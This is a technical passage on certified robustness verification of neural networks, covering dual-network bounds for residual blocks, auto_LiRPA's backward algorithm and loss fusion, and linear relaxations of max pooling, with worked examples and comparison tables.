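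The last row covers residual addition. The value $z_j$ feeds both the first layer of the branch and the later sum $z_i$, so its multiplier receives a contribution from each. The dual network therefore also has a skip connection, which runs backwards from the sum to the input of the block.

The bound is tighter than the one from interval arithmetic because the rule adds the two contributions with their signs and takes absolute values of slopes only at the end, in $\|\nu_1\|_1$. If the branch is a single matrix $W$, the rule gives $\nu_j = (I + W)^T \nu_i$, which yields the true radius $|I + W|\,r$ instead of the interval result $(I + |W|)\,r$. When no neuron is unstable, the bound is exact for any number of blocks.

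### A worked example

The block $y = x - \text{ReLU}(x)$ with $x \in [-1, 1]$ has the true range [-1, 0], for which IBP returned [-2, 1]. In the notation above, $z_1 = x$, $z_2 = \text{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $z_3 = z_1 - z_2$. The neuron is unstable with $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so its slope is 1/2 in both lines:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For the lower limit of $y$, we set $c = 1$, so $\nu_3 = -1$. The branch has weight -1 in the sum, so $\nu_2 = 1$. Passing this back through the ReLU gives 1/2, and the skip connection contributes -1, so $\nu_1 = -1/2$. The clean input is 0 and the radius is 1, so the perturbation lowers the bound by 1/2. The ReLU term, which uses only the contribution that came through the ReLU, lowers it by another 1/2. The resulting bound, $y \ge -1$, is exact.

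For the upper limit, we bound $-y$ from below with $c = -1$. All the multipliers change sign, so $\nu_1 = 1/2$. The ReLU term vanishes because the contribution through the ReLU is now negative. This gives $-y \ge -1/2$, or $y \le 0.5$.

The computed range is therefore [-1, 0.5], half as wide as the IBP interval but still wider than the true range. The excess comes from the fixed slope of the lower line. A lower line with slope 1 would give $y \le x - x = 0$, which is the exact upper limit. If $x$ lies in [0.5, 0.7] instead, the neuron is always on and the two contributions to $\nu_1$ cancel. The method then returns exactly 0, whereas IBP returned [-0.2, 0.2].

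### Max pooling

For max pooling, Wong and colleagues refer to the conjugate derived by Dvijotham and colleagues. To compute it, one assumes in turn that each neuron in the pooling window is the largest, and finds its worst value by binary search. The result is valid, but it does not provide the linear rule for the multipliers that the fast algorithms below require.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, instead build the maximum from ReLUs, updating a running maximum $m$ to $m + \text{ReLU}(z - m)$ for each neuron $z$ in the window. Since $m$ reaches the sum both directly and through the ReLU, each update is a small residual block, and the dual layers in the table are enough to handle it. Bai and colleagues apply this only to plain chains and leave residual networks to future work.

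The construction can give tighter or looser bounds than the interval rule. For the neurons $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$, with both inputs in [-1, 1], it gives the exact range [-1, 2] for the maximum, while the interval rule gives [-2, 2]. The exact result assumes that the difference $a - b = 2x_2$ is also bounded through the dual network. Bai and colleagues save time by subtracting the intervals of the two neurons, which here would give [-4, 4] for the difference and raise the upper limit of the maximum from 2 to 3. For two independent neurons in [0, 4] and [1, 2], the construction gives [0.4, 4.4], while the interval rule gives the exact range [1, 4].

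### AutoDual

The ReLU rule needs limits on every neuron's input. Theorem 1 can supply these too, if one treats the neuron as the output of a shorter network and computes $J$ once with $c = 1$ and once with $c = -1$. Doing this with a new backward pass for each layer would repeat much of the work. AutoDual, the algorithm of Wong and colleagues, avoids the repetition when all the rules are linear:

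1. It starts with the limits $x - \varepsilon$ and $x + \varepsilon$ on the image.
2. At each new layer it uses the limits found so far to fix the dual layer, which for a ReLU means filling in $D_i$.
3. For every earlier layer it keeps a matrix of coefficients that link that layer to the current one. To move forward, it multiplies the matrices of the layers that feed the new one by their dual rules and adds the products. A residual addition has two such products.
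4. It computes the new layer's limits from these matrices and goes on to the next layer.

When the algorithm finishes, it has the bounds for all layers and the complete dual network. An implementation can leave out connections that do not exist and compute bounds only where a later rule needs them.

Wong and colleagues compare this to automatic differentiation, which deep-learning software uses to compute gradients. Each operation comes with its local derivative, and the software combines these derivatives for whatever network the user has written. Where a value feeds several operations, the software adds their gradients, just as $\nu_j$ adds the contributions of the branch and the skip connection. The dual network is almost the ordinary backward pass, with $D_i$ in place of the ReLU's derivative of 0 or 1.

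The analogy is imperfect because exact local derivatives combine into an exact gradient, while the bound obtained by combining valid local bounds is valid but may be loose. A gradient also describes the network at a single point, whereas $J$ must hold over a whole region, so AutoDual needs the limits of earlier layers before setting up the next rule.

For training, one computes $J$ for every wrong class and passes the negated bounds to the cross-entropy loss in place of the class scores. Wong and Kolter prove that the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The computation is differentiable, including the limits on the neurons, so the network can be trained with the usual gradient methods.

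### Random projections

Exact bounds take a lot of computation because they contain absolute values and positive parts. An offset term such as $b_i^T \nu_{i+1}$ is linear, so a single vector sent through the dual network gives it for all neurons of a later layer at once. The norm $\|\nu_1\|_1$ is not linear, so computing it for every neuron requires all the coefficients separately, which means sending one vector through the network for each input value (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). The ReLU terms likewise need one vector for each unstable neuron. Both the number of vectors and the computation per vector grow with the number of hidden units, so the total grows quadratically. Wong and Kolter needed about five hours to train a small MNIST network, two to three orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary training.

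Wong and colleagues estimate the norms during training instead. They draw a matrix $R$ with $r$ columns of independent random numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, and use

$$\|\nu_1\|_1 \approx \text{median}\big(|\nu_1^T R|\big).$$

This works because a sum of standard Cauchy variables with weights $a_1, a_2, \dots$ has the same distribution as a single such variable multiplied by $|a_1| + |a_2| + \dots$, and the absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable has median 1. The mean can't be used instead because, as Li, Hastie and Church explain in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l_1*, the Cauchy distribution has no finite mean.

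The ReLU terms reduce to the same problem. Since $[\nu]_+ = (|\nu| + \nu)/2$ and $l$ is negative,

$$\sum_n l_n[\nu_n]_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(-\sum_n |l_n \nu_n| + \sum_n l_n \nu_n\Big),$$

with both sums over the unstable neurons. The first is again a norm to estimate, and the second is linear and needs one extra vector.

With a fixed $r$, the computation required grows only linearly with the number of hidden units. On a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory on one graphics card at roughly 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate handled 4.2 million in under a second. Wong and colleagues used 50 projections in most training runs. On MNIST, they found that even 10 gave a test error comparable to that of exact training. With 50 projections, however, their small network had a slightly higher certified error than with exact bounds (4.99% against 4.48%).

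The estimate is not a certificate, because it can fall below the true norm and make $J$ too high. The standard deviation of the estimate with 50 projections is about 22% of the norm, according to the large-sample formula of Li, Hastie and Church. With 20 or fewer, the median is also severely biased upwards. Errors also carry over from layer to layer. If the estimated limits of an unstable neuron are too narrow, the algorithm may treat it as always on or always off, and the rules that rely on this are then no longer valid.

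Wong and colleagues therefore compute the exact bound at test time, when they no longer have to store gradients. For networks too large for this, they propose a certificate that holds with high probability. They replace the median with a geometric mean, for which Li, Hastie and Church prove explicit error limits, and enlarge each estimate by a safety factor. A certificate for Wong and Kolter's MNIST network involves 6,572 estimates. For each one, Wong and colleagues take the largest of ten geometric means, each computed from 200 projections, and increase it by about 28% so that all the estimates are safe at once with 99% probability.

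### Validity and tightness

Theorem 1 holds for any weights and any network without cycles, provided that each $h_i$ is an upper bound on its conjugate. One can check this condition for each operation separately, and no combination of correct dual layers can produce a false certificate. But the theorem does not guarantee that $J$ is close to the true margin.

Some looseness remains in the bound even with exact conjugates and the best possible multipliers. Wong and colleagues leave this out when they write that the bound's strength depends entirely on how closely each dual layer follows its conjugate. Take $y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with both inputs in [-1, 1]. The true maximum is 2. Each ReLU has an input in [-2, 2], and the upper lines add up to $x_1 + 2$, which gives a bound of 3, compared with 4 from interval arithmetic. Each line is already the best possible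 one for its own neuron, so no other choice of slopes helps.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit is general. Under mild conditions, the best bound from this kind of dual equals the best bound from relaxing each nonlinear layer separately. They state that their results extend to skip connections. Using the dual saves computation because any multipliers give a valid bound, so there is no need to solve the linear program, but the bound cannot be tighter than the one the program gives.

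In the example $y = x - \text{ReLU}(x)$, the fixed slopes account for the entire excess of 0.5, because the linear program would return the exact range. But when Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the optimal layer-wise relaxation for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it improved only slightly on Wong and Kolter's bound.

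## Proofs for general networks: linear bounds on any computational graph

Dual layers cover skip connections, but they represent every value as a sum of terms that each depend on one earlier value. The attention layers of a transformer contain many products of two perturbed values, which don't fit this form. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction. The accompanying software library, auto_LiRPA, computes bounds for networks written in PyTorch without the user having to derive anything by hand. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, the paper's collective name for CROWN, the dual method of Wong and Kolter, and several similar algorithms.

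Xu and colleagues describe the earlier extensions to residual networks, recurrent networks and transformers as separate implementations, each tied to one architecture. That description fits the software better than the theory, since dual layers could already be combined freely in any network without cycles. For certified training, the main gain is speed. The paper gives a faster way to compute bounds inside the network and a training loss whose computation does not grow with the number of classes.

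### Nodes and rules

Every value in the network is a node, and a node's predecessors are the nodes whose arrows lead into it. An independent node has no predecessors and holds either a weight matrix or an input such as the image. A dependent node applies one operation to the values of its predecessors. A residual addition has two predecessors, the skip connection and the end of the branch.

Each type of operation needs a rule that bounds a term $A_i h_i$, through which the output depends on the value $h_i$ of some node. The rule returns two linear functions of the node's predecessors, one never above this term and one never below it. For an affine map $Wz + b$, both functions are $A_i W z + A_i b$, so this step adds no error. For a ReLU, the rule uses the two lines of the linear relaxation. For a lower bound, positive coefficients take the lower line and negative coefficients take the upper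 one; for an upper bound, the choices are swapped.

Products work in the same way, with planes instead of lines. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, then $x - l_x$ and $y - l_y$ are never negative, and neither is their product. Multiplying it out gives

$$xy \;\ge\; l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y.$$

Li and colleagues list this plane and a second one as lower bounds on the product, and two more as upper bounds. They note that any weighted average of the lower planes is also a valid lower bound, and likewise for the upper planes.

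The rules for ReLUs and products require limits on the predecessors' values, called intermediate bounds. Methods differ in how much computation they need mostly because they obtain these bounds in different ways.

### Forward and backward mode

In forward mode, the algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on every node's value, each a linear function of the network's input. It starts at the input, where both bounds are the input itself, and works towards the output. At an affine layer, the lower bound uses the predecessor's lower bound where the weight is positive and its upper bound where the weight is negative, and the upper bound does the reverse.

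Backward mode works from the output to the input, as CROWN does for plain chains, and keeps only the coefficients that relate the output to the nodes it has not yet replaced.

Xu and colleagues compare the modes on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. IBP bounds the output by [-56, 32], forward mode by [-56, 24.3] and backward mode by [-42, 24.3]. The true range, which one can work out by hand for a network this small, is about [-33, 18.9].

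Backward mode gives the better lower bound because it combines a shared neuron's coefficients before bounding the neuron. The output is $\text{ReLU}(b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a)$, where $a$ and $b$ both increase with the first neuron of the first hidden layer. To find the lowest output, forward mode combines a high estimate of $a$ with a low estimate of $b$, so it counts the neuron as active in one place and as zero in the other. Backward mode adds the neuron's coefficients, -3.5 through $a$ and +2 through $b$, to get -1.5 before choosing which line to use. The same addition makes backward mode suitable for skip connections.

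### The backward algorithm

At every stage the algorithm maintains two inequalities,

$$\sum_i \underline{A}_i h_i + \underline{d} \;\le\; h_o \;\le\; \sum_i \overline{A}_i h_i + \overline{d},$$

where $h_o$ is the output, the matrices $A_i$ hold the coefficients, and the $d$ are constants.

1. For each node, count the successors through which the output depends on it.
2. Give the output the coefficient 1 (the identity matrix if it has several entries) and all other nodes the coefficient 0. Both inequalities then state that the output equals itself. Put the output in a queue.
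3. Take a node from the queue and use its rule to replace its term with linear functions of its predecessors.
4. Add the new coefficients to those that the predecessors already have, add the new constants to $d$, and set the node's own coefficients to 0.
5. Lower the count of each of these predecessors by one. If a count reaches 0 and the node is not independent, put the node in the queue.
6. When the queue is empty, only independent nodes have coefficients. Compute the minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper function over the input region.

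The counts ensure that the algorithm processes a node only after all its successors. Without them, it would process the input of a residual block once for the skip connection and again for the branch. The number of visits would double with each block, so the algorithm would visit the input of eight consecutive blocks $2^8 = 256$ times. The two contributions would also pass through earlier ReLUs separately, so they could no longer cancel before the algorithm chose a line. Each count includes only successors that lead to the chosen output. When that output is a hidden neuron that needs intermediate bounds, the algorithm doesn't process later layers, so a count that included them would not reach 0.

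Constants, by contrast, must each enter the bound only once, however many predecessors the node has. For a block that computes $x + F(x) + 5$, sending the 5 along both paths would add 10 to the bound instead of 5. Xu and colleagues collect the constants in a single running total. In their implementation, LeCates and Wu pass each constant to the first predecessor only.

### The residual example

The block $y = x - \text{ReLU}(x)$ with $x \in [-1, 1]$ has three nodes: $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_1)$ and $h_3 = h_1 - h_2$. The input $h_1$ has two successors and $h_2$ has one. Subtraction is linear, so the first step gives $h_1$ the coefficient 1 and $h_2$ the coefficient -1 in both the lower and the upper bound. Now $h_2$ has no unprocessed successors, and $h_1$ still has one.

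Next comes the ReLU, with the upper line $\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}$ as before and a lower line $\alpha x$ whose slope is now free. Its coefficient is -1, so the lower bound on $y$ uses the upper line. This adds -1/2 to the coefficient of $x$, which becomes 1 - 1/2 = 1/2, and -1/2 to the constant. The upper bound on $y$ uses the lower line, which adds $-\alpha$ to the coefficient:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; y \;\le\; (1 - \alpha)\,x.$$

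The lower limit is -1, which is exact, and the upper limit is $1 - \alpha$. A lower slope of $\alpha = 0$ gives [-1, 1], and $\alpha = 1$ gives the exact range [-1, 0]. The fixed slope of 1/2 in the dual-layer method gave [-1, 0.5], and IBP gave [-2, 1].

Slopes 0 and 1 tie under CROWN's least-area rule here, and Xu and colleagues break the tie by choosing 0, the worst choice for this block. Tuning the slope solves the problem, since the upper bound $1 - \alpha$ falls steadily as α rises. LeCates and Wu tune separate sets of slopes for the lower and upper bounds, because the best values often differ.

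When the intermediate bounds are interval bounds, a slope of 0 guarantees that the linear relaxation is never looser than IBP. A slope of 1 does not guarantee this, as the toy network $2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ showed. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest slope 0 as an option for training.

### Soundness

Their Theorem 1 states that when the backward algorithm stops, the two linear functions enclose the output for every permitted input. Both functions start out equal to the output, so the inequalities hold at first. Each step then replaces one term of the lower function with something no larger and one term of the upper function with something no smaller, so the inequalities remain true. A lemma shows that the algorithm visits every dependent node exactly once, so it ends with coefficients on independent nodes only.

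As with dual layers, the theorem assumes that every rule is valid, and it does not guarantee tight bounds. Each node's intermediate bounds must also contain every value the node can take.

### The cost of intermediate bounds

Let $r$ be the amount of computation in one ordinary pass through the network. A backward pass for a single output number takes $O(r)$, about as much as computing a gradient. For a classifier with $K$ classes it takes $O(Kr)$, because every node then has $K$ rows of coefficients.

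The tightest common method also computes the intermediate bounds with backward passes, treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output. This takes $O(Nr)$ time, where $N$ is the number of neurons that need bounds, often hundreds of thousands. Forward mode takes $O(D_x r)$ time, where $D_x$ is the number of perturbed inputs. A faster compromise is to compute all intermediate bounds with IBP and run one backward pass from the output. CROWN-IBP, an earlier training method, used this approach for plain chains of layers, and Xu and colleagues extend it to any computational graph.

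Two blocks are enough to show the loss of precision. Let $y = x - \text{ReLU}(x)$ as before and $z = y - \text{ReLU}(y)$. Since $y$ is never positive, $z$ equals $y$ and its true range is again [-1, 0]. With all lower slopes at 0, the methods give the following ranges.

| Method | Cost | Range for $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| IBP throughout | $O(r)$ | [-3, 1] |
| IBP for intermediate bounds, one backward pass | $O(Kr)$ | [-1.33, 1] |
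| Forward mode throughout | $O(D_x r)$ | [-1, 1] |
| Backward passes throughout | $O(Nr)$ | [-1, 1] |

IBP bounds $y$ by [-2, 1], so the upper line for the second ReLU is $(y + 2)/3$, which is too high. The lower limit of -1.33 comes entirely from upper lines, so no choice of lower slopes can improve it. If backward passes supply the intermediate bounds and the first ReLU has a lower slope of 1, the upper bound on $y$ drops to 0, so the second neuron is always off and the algorithm returns the exact range. A single backward pass therefore recovers much of the cancellation across skip connections, but its bounds still include some of the widening from IBP in earlier blocks.

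LeCates and Wu save work by running extra backward passes only for layers in which interval bounds leave some neurons unstable. On residual networks for CIFAR-100 (colour photographs in 100 classes), their software still took an average of 13 seconds per instance on an A100 graphics card, compared with 25 seconds for auto_LiRPA. Both times include 20 rounds of slope tuning. These times are practical for verification but too long for training, which must process tens of thousands of images in every epoch.

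### Loss fusion

Even the single backward pass requires a lot of computation when there are many classes, because each node carries one row per class. This is 200 rows for Tiny ImageNet and 1,000 for ImageNet. Loss fusion avoids this by making the loss the output of the graph. The loss is one number, so each node needs only one row, and the complexity falls from $O(Kr)$ to $O(r)$, the same order as IBP.

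Let $g_i$ be the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the score of class $i$. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L = \log S, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-g_i},$$

where the correct class contributes $e^0 = 1$. The older method computes a lower limit for each margin and inserts these limits into the formula. Loss fusion instead computes an upper limit for $S$ with one backward pass and takes the logarithm at the end. The exponential function curves upwards, so the straight line between the two ends of its interval lies above it and can serve as the relaxation.

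In the statement of their Theorem 3, Xu and colleagues mistakenly call the bound on $S$ a lower bound. The proof in the appendix bounds $S$ from above, which is necessary because a lower bound on $S$ could be small even when the worst-case loss is large.

The theorem states that the fused bound is at least as tight as the older one if both use the same limits on the margins. It can be tighter because the margins need not all be at their worst for the same image. Suppose there are two wrong classes, with margins $2 + x$ and $2 - x$ for $x \in [-1, 1]$. Each margin can fall to 1, so the older method bounds the loss by $\log(1 + 2e^{-1}) \approx 0.55$. The coefficients of $x$ cancel in the fused calculation, and the bound is $\log(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-3}) \approx 0.35$, which is exact.

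In practice the two methods use different limits on the margins, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The limits come from the backward pass without fusion but from IBP with fusion, because the margins are then intermediate values. Suppose there is a single wrong class, whose margin is at least 1 according to the backward pass but lies in [-1, 5] according to IBP. The method without fusion bounds the loss by about 0.31. The fused method must draw its line over the wider IBP interval, so its bound is 1.03, not far below the 1.31 of pure IBP. Fusion reliably saves computation, but whether it also tightens the bound depends on the network.

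Xu and colleagues measured the savings on CIFAR-10 with four graphics cards and batches of 256 images. DenseNet concatenates the outputs of earlier layers, WideResNet is a residual network with many channels per layer, and ResNeXt has residual blocks with several parallel branches. The table gives the time per epoch and memory use.

| Network | Ordinary training | IBP | Linear bounds, no fusion | Linear bounds with fusion |
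|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 with batch normalisation | 11.9 s, 4.4 GB | 22.2 s, 7.1 GB | 56.1 s, 20.5 GB | 33.4 s, 10.3 GB |
| DenseNet | 22.1 s, 6.6 GB | 54.4 s, 16.8 GB | out of memory | 90.8 s, 27.5 GB |
| WideResNet | 19.4 s, 7.2 GB | 43.7 s, 13.5 GB | out of memory | 74.8 s, 22.0 GB |
| ResNeXt | 14.8 s, 4.7 GB | 32.4 s, 11.3 GB | 132.7 s, 43.7 GB | 55.8 s, 18.6 GB |

With fusion, training WideResNet took 3.85 times as long as ordinary training. Fused linear bounds took 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as IBP on all four networks, which is a noticeable difference even if the times are of "the same order".

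The out-of-memory entries depend on the batch size. With a batch of 160 images, the largest that fitted, WideResNet ran without fusion but took 19.6 times as long as ordinary training. Fusion raised the maximum batch to 550 images and lowered the factor to 5.4. The gap is far wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the factor for ResNeXt was 259 without fusion and 5.6 with it. DenseNet and WideResNet did not fit in memory without fusion, even with one image per card. The 400 warmup epochs that Xu and colleagues used on Tiny ImageNet would have taken ResNeXt about 26 days without fusion, compared with about 13 hours with it.

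Xu and colleagues use linear bounds for only part of training. During warmup, they blend these with interval bounds, giving the interval bounds more weight as the radius grows, and they finish with pure IBP. On CIFAR-10, they use linear bounds in 800 of 2,000 epochs. They also compute the final certified errors with IBP. The linear bounds therefore serve mainly to guide the network through warmup, which gave lower certified errors than IBP alone on every architecture compared.

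### Adding an operation

As with dual layers, a new operation needs only its own rule. auto_LiRPA's documentation index lists four methods for such a rule: the ordinary computation, the interval rule, the forward rule and the backward rule. According to the *Custom Operators* page, the user writes the operation so that the library can recognise it when converting the network to a graph, puts the bounding rules in a separate class, and registers that class under the operation's name. A mistake in one rule can invalidate every certificate for a network that contains the operation.

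The library has grown a good deal since 2020. A partial list of supported operations that Li and colleagues published in 2026 includes products, quotients, powers, trigonometric functions, maxima, matrix products, concatenation and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The *auto_LiRPA* change log, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, dates slope tuning for max pooling to July 2021. The library can also bound a network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. It adds nodes that compute the derivatives by the chain rule, then runs the usual algorithm on the larger graph. An update in December 2025 extended this to more activation functions, including tanh and sigmoid. The library also supplies the bounds for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's 2025 annual competition.

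### Where generality ends

Having a valid rule for every operation guarantees valid bounds, but they may be too loose to be useful. Suppose a network computes $x^2$ as a product of $x$ with itself, for $x \in [-1, 1]$. The plane given above becomes $x^2 \ge -2x - 1$, which gives a lower bound of -3. Plain interval multiplication gives -1, and the true minimum is 0. The library has a separate rule for squares, but not for every combination of operations that uses the same value more than once.

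Xu and colleagues' experiments with text classifiers show the same thing on a larger scale. An adversary may replace up to six words of a sentence with synonyms from a fixed list. For a linear bound, an algorithm can easily find the worst replacements by going through the sentence word by word and recording the lowest value reached so far for each number of replacements. Xu and colleagues applied this method to an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time, and to a small transformer, both after ordinary training.

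The LSTM classified 84.9% of unaltered sentences correctly. When one word could be replaced, its certified accuracy was 0.6% with IBP and 0% with forward mode, with or without a backward pass. For the transformer, IBP also certified 0.6%, but forward mode followed by a backward pass certified 65.0%. The library could compute bounds for both architectures, but they were informative only for the transformer. Xu and colleagues had also modified the standard transformer, removing the variance from its normalisation layers to make it easier to verify.

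Certified training, with IBP for the intermediate bounds and one backward pass, raised average certified accuracy against six replaced words to 76.6% for the LSTM and 77.4% for the transformer. It lowered clean accuracy by about 5.5 and 3.5 points, respectively.

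## Tests on networks already trained

To compare two bounds fairly, researchers apply both to the same trained network. They usually measure the certified radius, which is the largest perturbation radius at which the verifier can still prove an image's classification. They find this radius by binary search and average it over several images. Because the weights are the same, a larger certified radius can only come from a tighter bound.

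Comparing bounds on a network already trained cannot show whether training with the tighter bound would produce a better network. IBP is usually the best bound to train with, but it would do worse in almost every comparison in this section. Most of the networks below had ordinary rather than certified training.

### CNN-Cert

CNN-Cert, the verifier of Boopathy and colleagues, was one of the first to have linear rules for residual blocks, batch normalisation and max pooling. It treats a residual block as one unit consisting of a convolution $W_1$, a ReLU, a second convolution and the addition. Replacing the ReLU with its two lines gives a linear upper bound $Az_1 + B$ on the output of the second convolution, where $z_1 = W_1x + b_1$ is the output of the first. Adding the skip connection gives

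$$x + F(x) \;\le\; (AW_1 + I)\,x + Ab_1 + B,$$

and the lower bound has the same form. Adding the identity matrix $I$ to $AW_1$ lets the branch and the skip connection cancel, as with dual layers. Batch normalisation only rescales and shifts the bounds.

Boopathy and colleagues tested small MNIST networks on ten images, each paired with a randomly chosen wrong class. They also ran attacks, which give an upper limit on the true robust radius. The second-to-last column gives the attack radius divided by the certified radius, which is the most the bound could be loose by.

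| Network | Certified radius | Attack radius | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet with max pooling | 0.0120 | 0.1705 | 14.2 | 9.5 s |
| LeNet without pooling | 0.0273 | 0.1240 | 4.5 | 10.1 s |
| Four layers with batch normalisation | 0.0105 | 0.0785 | 7.5 | 2.4 s |
| Four layers without it | 0.0492 | 0.1488 | 3.0 | 1.7 s |
| Two residual blocks | 0.0197 | 0.0348 | 1.8 | 2.3 s |
| Three residual blocks | 0.0202 | 0.0423 | 2.1 | 10.0 s |
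| Four residual blocks | 0.0166 | 0.0676 | 4.1 | 28.2 s |

The network with pooling has less than half the certified radius of the one without, although the attack needed a larger perturbation to fool it. This suggests looser bounds rather than a more fragile network, unless the attack was worse at finding small perturbations for the pooled network. With batch normalisation, the certified radius falls by a factor of 4.7, while the perturbation the attack needed falls by a factor of only 1.9.

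The networks in each of these pairs were trained separately, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pooling or batch normalisation on the bounds. Boopathy and colleagues suggest using CNN-Cert to search for more robust architectures. Such a search would also favour architectures that are no more robust but happen to get tighter bounds from CNN-Cert.

On residual networks, the paper compares bounds only for the ReLU. Choosing the slope of the lower line separately, instead of making it parallel to the upper line, raised the certified radius by 8 to 13% without taking longer. The paper's best-known speed figures, up to 17 times faster than an earlier linear method and 366 times faster than a dual linear program, were measured on plain networks. Certifying a radius of 0.0003 for a seven-layer network with pooling on Tiny ImageNet took about an hour and a half per image.

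### Linear bounds for max pooling

Unlike a ReLU, which has one best upper line, the maximum of several inputs has no obvious best upper bound, and *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that there is no agreed standard relaxation for it. The verifiers CNN-Cert, DeepPoly, Ti-Lin and MaxLin each bound it with one plane above and one below. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly; Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) introduced Ti-Lin in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*; and Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced MaxLin in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*.

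Let the inputs $x_k$ lie in $[l_k, u_k]$. If one input is always the largest, the maximum equals that input and all four methods are exact. Otherwise their upper bounds turn out to be members of one family:

$$U_c(x) = c + \sum_k \frac{\max(u_k - c,\, 0)}{u_k - l_k}\,(x_k - l_k).$$

This is valid for any level $c$ that is at least as high as every lower limit. Suppose $x_m$ is the largest input. If $u_m \le c$, then $x_m$ cannot exceed $c$. If $u_m > c$, the term for $x_m$ plus $c$ is a line that starts at $c \ge l_m$ and ends at $u_m$, so it never drops below $x_m$. The other terms are never negative.

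The methods differ in the level they choose:

- DeepPoly takes the largest upper limit, which makes the bound constant.
- MaxLin takes the second-largest upper limit. If input $i$ has the largest upper limit and $j$ the second-largest, the bound is $u_j + \frac{u_i - u_j}{u_i - l_i}(x_i - l_i)$.
- Ti-Lin sorts all the limits, upper and lower together, and takes the third-largest.
- CNN-Cert first discards inputs that can never be the largest. It then picks the level at which the slopes add up to 1, or the nearest level between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

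Any single input is a valid lower bound on the maximum, since the maximum is never below it. DeepPoly uses the input with the highest lower limit, while Ti-Lin and MaxLin use the input whose interval has the highest midpoint. CNN-Cert uses a weighted sum of the inputs, with the same slopes as its upper bound.

For $x_1$ in [0, 4] and $x_2$ in [1, 2], the interval rule gives [1, 4], and the four methods give the following.

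| Method | Upper bound | Highest value | Lower bound | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 4 | 4 | $x_2$ | 1 |
| CNN-Cert | $0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 1.2$ | 4.4 | $0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$ | 0.4 |
| Ti-Lin | $0.75x_1 + x_2$ | 5 | $x_1$ | 0 |
| MaxLin | $0.5x_1 + 2$ | 4 | $x_1$ | 0 |

Taken alone, only DeepPoly's lower bound is as good as the interval bound of 1. The other three are worse, so a verifier should keep the interval bound for the pooled neuron itself.

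The planes become useful when a later layer combines the maximum with the inputs to the pooling layer, and the lower bound that looked worst in the table can then be the best. Suppose a skip connection carries $x_1$ past the pooling layer and the next neuron computes $\max(x_1, x_2) - x_1$, whose true range is [0, 2]. Intervals give [-3, 4], and DeepPoly's planes do no better. CNN-Cert gives [-1.2, 2], and MaxLin and Ti-Lin both give exactly [0, 2].

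### The sense in which a bound is tightest

Xiao, Bai and colleagues call a linear bound "neuron-wise tightest" if the volume between it and the true function is as small as possible over the box of inputs. The average of a plane over a box is its value at the centre, so the tightest upper bound is the valid plane that is lowest there. In the example, every valid upper plane is at least 3 at the centre, (2, 1.5), because the centre is halfway between the opposite corners (4, 1) and (0, 2), where the maximum is 4 and 2 respectively.

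Ti-Lin reaches this value of 3, as do MaxLin and CNN-Cert. CNN-Cert matches the other two here because there are only two inputs. For a window of four neurons that each lie in [0, 4], its upper bound is 3 plus the average of the inputs, so it can be as high as 7, while the other three methods return the constant 4. MaxLin matches Ti-Lin for any number of inputs, since both planes have the value $(u_i + u_j)/2$ at the centre.

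Xiao, Ma and colleagues argue for minimising the volume over a whole block, a ReLU followed by max pooling, and they prove that MaxLin's upper bound is tightest in this "block-wise" sense. The proof mistakenly scales the plane as if it had no constant term, but the conclusion still holds because the ReLU's upper line maps the centre of its input interval to the centre of its output interval. However, by the same argument, Ti-Lin's upper bound is equally tight block-wise. Their simulation still shows a smaller average volume for MaxLin, which the formulas do not explain.

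A more convincing explanation is the difference in the highest value each plane reaches. MaxLin's upper bound never exceeds the largest upper limit, while Ti-Lin's can exceed it by $u_j - c$, which is 1 in the example. Networks that classify 3D point clouds pool over many points at once, and results on them offer some support for this explanation. On one such network, which takes 128 points, Xiao, Ma and colleagues certified 14.8% of objects at radius 0.005 with MaxLin, 4.6% with DeepPoly, whose upper bound is a constant, and 2.3% with Ti-Lin, whose bound is supposedly the tightest.

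### Measured gains

Both papers tested convolutional networks with ReLU, max pooling and batch normalisation, using ten images per network. The table gives some of the certified radii for the l-infinity norm.

| Network | Neurons | CNN-Cert | DeepPoly | Ti-Lin (2022 paper) | Ti-Lin (2024 paper) | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 36,584 | 0.0132 | 0.0228 | 0.0257 | 0.0184 | 0.0208 |
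| MNIST, 5 layers | 52,872 | 0.0129 | 0.0206 | 0.0238 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 49,320 | 0.00108 | 0.00162 | 0.00190 | 0.00129 | 0.00147 |
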